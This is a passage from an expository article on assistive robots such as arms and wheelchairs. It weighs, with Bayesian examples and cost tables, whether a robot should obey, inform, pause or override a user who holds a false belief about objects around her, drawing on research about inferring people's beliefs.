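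A user who is mistaken about the table might also judge the robot differently at different times. If the arm moves right while she pushes left, she will probably feel that it is disobeying her. Once it has passed the kettle and she sees the mug, she may be grateful, or annoyed that the robot moved her hand instead of telling her. A single rating at the end would mix her earlier and later reactions. The care-home residents who tried the wheelchairs were also divided about being stopped or steered.

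## Deciding whether to obey, override or inform

The main schemes differ in what they assume the user knows. The table shows how each would respond to the user in the kitchen, who pushes left because she doesn't know that her mug is now on the right.

| Scheme | What it assumes the user knows | What it does with the push to the left |
|---|---|---|
| Policy blending | Where everything is | Moves left, towards the glass |
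| Hindsight optimization | Where everything is | Moves left faster than she asked |
| Confidence in the best goal | Where everything is, though her goal may not be on the list | Takes most of the control and heads for the glass |
| Correction for device dynamics | Where everything is, but not how the device moves | Makes the leftward movement she expects |
| Altered or added views | Perhaps not where things are | Marks the mug, then obeys her |
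| Mutual adaptation | Where everything is, but not which goal is better | Steers right if it ranks the mug higher, then gives way if she refuses |
| Wheelchair collision avoidance | Where she is going, but not every obstacle | Obeys unless something is in the way |
| Model reconciliation | Perhaps more than the robot, perhaps less | Explains only if she asks |

Most of these schemes treat a command as evidence of what the user wants, given the world as the robot has recorded it. This assumption is still common. In *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026), for example, a goal becomes more probable the more closely the user's input resembles the motion the robot would make towards it.

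### Estimating the goal and the belief together

In the earlier Bayes calculation, the glass had a probability of 0.79 if the user knows about the swap, and the mug had 0.95 if she doesn't. A robot will rarely be sure whether she knows, so let q be the probability that she thinks the objects are still in their old places. The numbers below are only illustrative.

A user who wants the mug pushes left with probability 0.9 if she has the old layout in mind and 0.1 if she has the new one. Weighting these by q and 1 − q gives 0.1 + 0.8q. For a user who wants the glass, the same sum gives 0.9 − 0.8q. Multiplying by the priors gives each object's weight:

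mug: 0.7 × (0.1 + 0.8q)

glass: 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.8q)

The two weights are equal at q = 0.25. Above that, the mug is the likelier goal.

| q before the push | Probability that she wants the mug | Probability, after the push, that she has the old layout in mind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 0.8 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 1 |

The robot therefore needs only a one-in-four chance that she is mistaken, because she usually prefers the mug. If she liked both objects equally, that chance, q, would have to exceed 0.5. The last column shows that the push is also evidence about her belief, since a woman who usually wants the mug is more likely to push left if she doesn't know about the swap.

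When q is 0.5, the probability that she wants the mug stays at 0.70 however many times she pushes left, because a mistaken user who wants the mug and a well-informed user who wants the glass push left equally often. The robot needs other evidence to tell these two users apart.

*Joint Inference of States, Robot Knowledge, and Human (False-)Beliefs* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents a system that interprets reaches this way from video. In one scene, a man reaches for a milk box that someone has emptied. If he was out of the room when that happened, the system infers that he wants milk and chooses a full box to give him. If he watched, it infers that he wants to throw the box away. The system assumes that people keep believing what they last saw, so in effect it sets q to either 0 or 1.

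The researchers asked it 100 questions about single-camera videos, such as where a person thinks an object is or which object to hand over. It answered 94% correctly, compared with 46% for random guessing. When the person had a false belief, it answered 93% correctly. With four cameras and a dozen or more similar cups, it answered 81% of 200 questions correctly, compared with 39% for guessing. In a separate test with several cameras, it located objects correctly 88% of the time, so some of its mistakes about people's beliefs may have come from mislocating objects.

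### When the camera may be wrong

Now let r be the probability that the robot's camera has confused the mug with the glass. If it has, the objects are still in their old places, and we can assume the user knows this. If it hasn't, she has the old layout in mind with probability q, which we can set at 0.8.

| r before the push | Probability that she wants the mug | Probability that the arm should go right |
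|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 0.4 | 0.91 | 0.52 |

When r is 0.4, the robot can assign a 91% probability to her wanting the mug and still be almost completely uncertain which way to move. If the camera is wrong, the mug is on the left and the arm should follow her command exactly.

Her push is weak evidence of which of them is mistaken. It raises r only from 0.40 to 0.42, because the robot would expect a mistaken user to push left too. Besch and colleagues settle this kind of dispute by accepting the user's word, but a robot could first check its own record. Suppose it looks again from a better angle, and this second look is right 90% of the time. If the second look matches the first, r falls from 0.40 to about 0.07.

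### What each response costs

Once the robot has estimated how likely the command is to be mistaken, it can compare four responses. It can obey. It can inform her by saying or showing where the mug is while the arm continues to follow her commands. It can pause the arm, give her the same message and wait for her to confirm. Or it can override her and move the arm against her push.

Suppose we measure costs in seconds of the user's time. A message distracts her for 1 second and prevents 80% of mistakes. A pause takes 5 seconds and prevents 99%. An override costs 10 in annoyance, plus another 20 if she was right. Let w be the probability that her command is mistaken and H the cost of carrying out a mistaken command. The expected costs are then:

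obey = wH

inform = 1 + 0.2wH

pause = 5 + 0.01wH

override = 10 + 20(1 − w)

In the first two rows of the table, the arm is reaching for the mug, and a mistake wastes 20 seconds. In the last two, the arm is holding a jug of hot water, and the user wants to pour it where she thinks the mug is. A spill has a penalty of 500. In the last row, the jug has already tipped, so a message would come too late, and stopping the arm would leave the water running. The value w = 0.78 comes from the middle row of the previous table.

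| Situation | w | H | Obey | Inform | Pause | Override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching, with little reason for doubt | 0.02 | 20 | **0.4** | 1.1 | 5.0 | 29.6 |
| Reaching towards the glass | 0.78 | 20 | 15.6 | **4.1** | 5.2 | 14.4 |
| About to pour | 0.78 | 500 | 390 | 79 | **8.9** | 14.4 |
| Already pouring | 0.78 | 500 | 390 | 391 | 395 | **14.4** |

For an ordinary reach, obeying is best until the chance that the user is mistaken passes about 6%, and informing is best after that. Pausing is worthwhile when a mistake would do serious harm and there is still time to ask. With these numbers, pausing is also better than overriding unless the robot is certain that the user is wrong. Overriding is best only when the harm is too close for a message or a pause to prevent it, and then it is worth doing even if the chance of a mistake is only 6%.

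The override does little harm here because the robot only tips the jug upright, and the user can easily tip it again if she was right. If the robot poured the water on the right instead, a camera error could cause a spill there. If the loss from being wrong were 500, the expected loss from overriding would be 10 + 0.22 × 500 = 120. An emergency override should therefore bring the device to a safe state that is easy to undo, rather than continue with the robot's version of the task.

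Two theoretical papers reach similar conclusions. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) derives the behaviour of a robot that aims to preserve people's ability to reach their goals. Such a robot would sometimes ask for confirmation because a command might be a mistake. It would have a further reason to ask before an irreversible action, because the delay keeps the person's options open for longer. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a robot should help less when it is unsure of the goal and more when the surroundings tightly constrain safe movement.

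Waiting for more evidence delays the robot's help. *MindZero* (2026) describes the trade-off in a simulated building task, where a helper that infers the goal late can save the person little time, but one that commits early to the wrong goal has to undo its work.

Needless messages also make later ones less effective if people learn to ignore them. If messages about the mug prevented only 20% of mistakes instead of 80%, the expected loss from informing would rise from 4.1 to 13.5, and pausing would be better. A robot therefore needs a reasonably accurate estimate of q before it speaks.

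### Tracking what the user has seen

The most direct way to estimate q is to record what the user has had a chance to see. In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026) built a robot that maintains two maps of a house. One records where the robot has located objects, and the other records its estimate of where a person believes those objects are. Whenever the robot sees the person, it works out which objects are in their field of view and updates the second map. It also estimates the route the person took while out of sight.

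In the simulated test, a person came home to find that most objects in the house had moved, and walked through the rooms for about a minute with the robot following. The robot's estimate of where the person thought each object was had an average error of 0.36 metres. Giving the robot perfect object detection and perfect tracking of the person did not reduce this error. The simulator caused part of it, since the error was up to about 0.25 metres even when nothing had moved. An estimate that is off by 0.36 metres is accurate enough to identify the right room, but could put the mug on the wrong side of the table.

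The robot then picked out the objects the person was wrong about, and a language model chose which of these to mention for activities such as cooking or doing laundry. When given one object at a time, the model found only 41% of the relevant objects, but 77% of its choices were relevant. When given the whole list at once, it found 86% of the relevant objects, but only 56% of its choices were relevant.

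Kolb and colleagues favour the first method because they expect people to prefer missing some messages to receiving wrong ones. For every 100 relevant objects, the second method would mention 45 more than the first, but it would also send about 55 more needless messages. If, as in the kitchen example, a needless message wastes 1 second and a missed one can waste 20, the second method is better, at least until people start to ignore its messages.

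The simulated person noticed everything in view, which real people don't. Kolb and colleagues point out that nobody has yet collected data on what people in a real home or workplace are aware of. An arm on a wheelchair has one advantage over their robot, because it is always with the user. Suppose the arm's record shows that she has had no clear view of the table since the swap, so q is 0.95. If she pushes left, the mug's probability is then 0.93. If she has had a clear view and people notice such a change 90% of the time, q is 0.1 and the mug's probability after the same push is only 0.34.

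### Where the user has looked

Eye tracking can show whether the user looked at the mug while it was in view. Biswas, Gupta and colleagues use gaze to estimate which road users a driver is already aware of, so that a car can avoid unnecessary alerts (*Modeling Drivers' Situational Awareness from Eye Gaze for Driving Assistance*). But a driver can look straight at a cyclist without registering them, or notice one in peripheral vision.

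Researchers have mostly used gaze to predict goals when working with robot arms. In a study by Aronson and Admoni, 12 people at home watched by video as they steered an arm in the laboratory to one of two cups. The software combined gaze and joystick input in 47 attempts. Gaze indicated a goal within the first 20 seconds in 21 of these, later in nine, and not at all in 17. Attempts in which gaze indicated a goal early were significantly shorter than those that relied on the joystick alone. But when the software used only gaze, attempts took longer than with the joystick.

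These results suggest caution about using gaze to estimate q. People can complete a task without ever looking at the object they want, especially when they know the scene, so a user who never glances at the mug may still know it is there. Goal prediction from gaze can also repeat the joystick's error. The software matches each glance to the nearest object in its record, so if she looks left for her mug, it will count the glance as evidence that she wants the glass.

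### Users who forget

The user may also have seen the swap and forgotten it. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) model people who act sensibly on an imperfect memory. Their simulated user sees an object in one room of a small maze and must then walk to the matching object at one of two exits. At each step, the user has a fixed chance of forgetting what they saw. When that chance was 40%, users looked at the object for longer before leaving; when it was 70%, they went back to check, and users with no memory at all guessed.

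Software that watched these movements estimated how quickly the user forgot and what they currently remembered. The error in the estimated rate of forgetting fell by 90% within 45 steps. An assistant could then do nothing, remind the user of what they had seen, or tell them which way to go. Reminders carried a small penalty and directions a larger one. The assistant learned to do nothing for users with good memories, to give more hints to moderately forgetful users, and to give directions to those who would forget a reminder at once.

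The assistant's choices depend on the responses of the simulated users, who always believed a reminder but followed a direction only when they were unsure. If real users behave the same way, telling the user in the kitchen that the mug has moved would work better than telling her to go right, because she is sure the mug is on the left. Zhu and colleagues did not test this with people.

We can use the same idea to estimate how q changes over time. If she saw the swap but has a 2% chance each minute of forgetting it and falling back on the old layout, q starts at 0, passes 0.25 after about 15 minutes and reaches 0.45 after half an hour. A robot that only recorded that she had seen the swap would leave q at 0.

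### What language models can infer

Language models are now good at working out who knows what from a written account. In *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models histories of household events, some of which each person had missed, and asked where each person believed the objects were. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 99.4% of the questions correctly, GPT-6.1 Sol 94.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 71.2%.

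Claude made more errors about people who had received no new evidence (35.7%) than about people who had (7.6%). People without new evidence are the harder case for a kitchen robot, which has to remember that the user still believes something no longer true. When the researchers told Claude which object locations each person had learned of, its score rose to 92.3%.

A robot has to build such a history from what it sees, which is harder. *MindPower* (2025) tested models on videos in which a robot should correct someone's false belief, and people did better than the models overall. Open-source models improved considerably when dialogue stated the beliefs and goals.

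### Stepping in only when a false belief gets in the way

Even a robot that has identified a false belief may do better to say nothing. In *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a robot in a simulated home should act only when a false belief or an unmet goal blocks what a person is doing. In the paper's example, David is wrong about where an apple is. The robot stays silent while this makes no difference to him, then fetches the apple from the fridge once he has looked for it and not found it.

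The researchers' own system, MindClaw, keeps a table of where each object is and where each person thinks it is. Before acting, it checks whether a difference between the two is blocking the person. It stepped in at the right time in about 36% of the episodes that called for help, and stayed silent in 99.9% of those that didn't. It completed the task in 14.36% of episodes, compared with 3.80% for GPT-5.4, the best-performing model without this structure. When the researchers removed the table of beliefs, MindClaw completed no tasks.

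A model can get a perfect score for staying silent by never intervening. OneThinker did this and averaged 50% across the two intervention measures. MindClaw did better, but it still missed most of the occasions when someone needed help.

Correcting a user's false belief only once it blocks her is sensible when a mistake would do little harm, because it spares her corrections she doesn't need. A kitchen robot following this rule wouldn't announce that the salt cellar has moved. The rule works badly when the first sign of trouble is the harm itself. A user who pours hot water where her mug used to be meets no obstacle until the water hits the table. In such cases, the robot should warn her while she still has time to respond.

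### The case for deferring

A user is entitled to decide what her own arm or wheelchair does, even if she decides badly. One of the care-home residents who tried the wheelchairs asked for this. But obeying a command doesn't always respect the decision behind it. If the user in the kitchen has decided to have her mug, taking her to the glass goes against that decision. This is a good reason to tell her about the swap, but a much weaker reason to move the arm against her push, because once she knows, she can choose for herself.

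Robots also make mistakes, as when the fork kept returning to the wrong place. This is a stronger reason not to override the user than not to inform her. A wrong message can mislead her, but she can check it against what she sees, whereas a wrong movement forces her to struggle against the arm.

She may also have a goal that the robot doesn't know about. Suppose there is a 10% chance that she wants something else on the left, such as the sugar bowl. With q at 0.8 and an accurate camera, the probability that she wants the mug falls from 0.87 to 0.74. The lower probability is still high enough to justify a message, but it makes an override riskier.

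*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) presents a mathematical model of this choice. A person gives orders that are usually but not always the best ones, and the robot uses them to learn what the person values. The paper proves that if the robot's model of the person is correct, acting on its best estimate of those values, which sometimes requires disobeying, does at least as well on average as obeying every order, and better whenever the person is imperfect.

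In simulations, a robot whose model left out something the person cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Including irrelevant considerations in the model did less harm, because it made the robot more obedient, and the robot still ended up doing better than one that always obeyed.

Milli and colleagues therefore suggest a check. The robot obeys the first ten orders, then works out how many of them it would have followed if each had been the first order it received. A robot with a good model should follow nearly all of them, so if it would have refused many, it probably has the wrong model and should keep obeying.

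The model treats the person's errors as random, so if a user repeatedly pushed left because of a mistaken belief, a robot using the model would infer that the user values the glass. The proof supports the general claim that obedience has a drawback, but it doesn't show that a robot can recognise a mistaken belief.

### The case for overriding

The argument for overriding is most convincing when injury is seconds away. A wheelchair driver heading for a step she hasn't seen may not have time to hear a warning and react, and a needless stop would do her little harm. But the robot must detect the danger correctly, and some wheelchairs can't detect drops. A robot should therefore override only for hazards it can identify reliably, and only with a movement that is safe even if the robot is wrong.

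Another argument is that people would approve of some corrections if they knew the facts. The sip-and-puff users strongly preferred software that replaced their slips, and the user in the kitchen might well be pleased to find the arm at her mug. But the robot would have to predict her approval using the same model that might have been wrong about her goal or the mug's position. When there is time, the robot can ask her instead.

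When there won't be time to consult the user, she can decide beforehand what the robot should do. For example, she could tell the arm to stop pouring whenever it detects no cup under the spout. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* predicts that a robot designed to preserve people's options would make binding commitments about how it will respond to commands, because people can plan better when they know what the robot will do. The robot would still have to explain afterward why it stepped in. If it tips the jug upright without telling her that the mug has moved, she will probably try to pour in the same place again.
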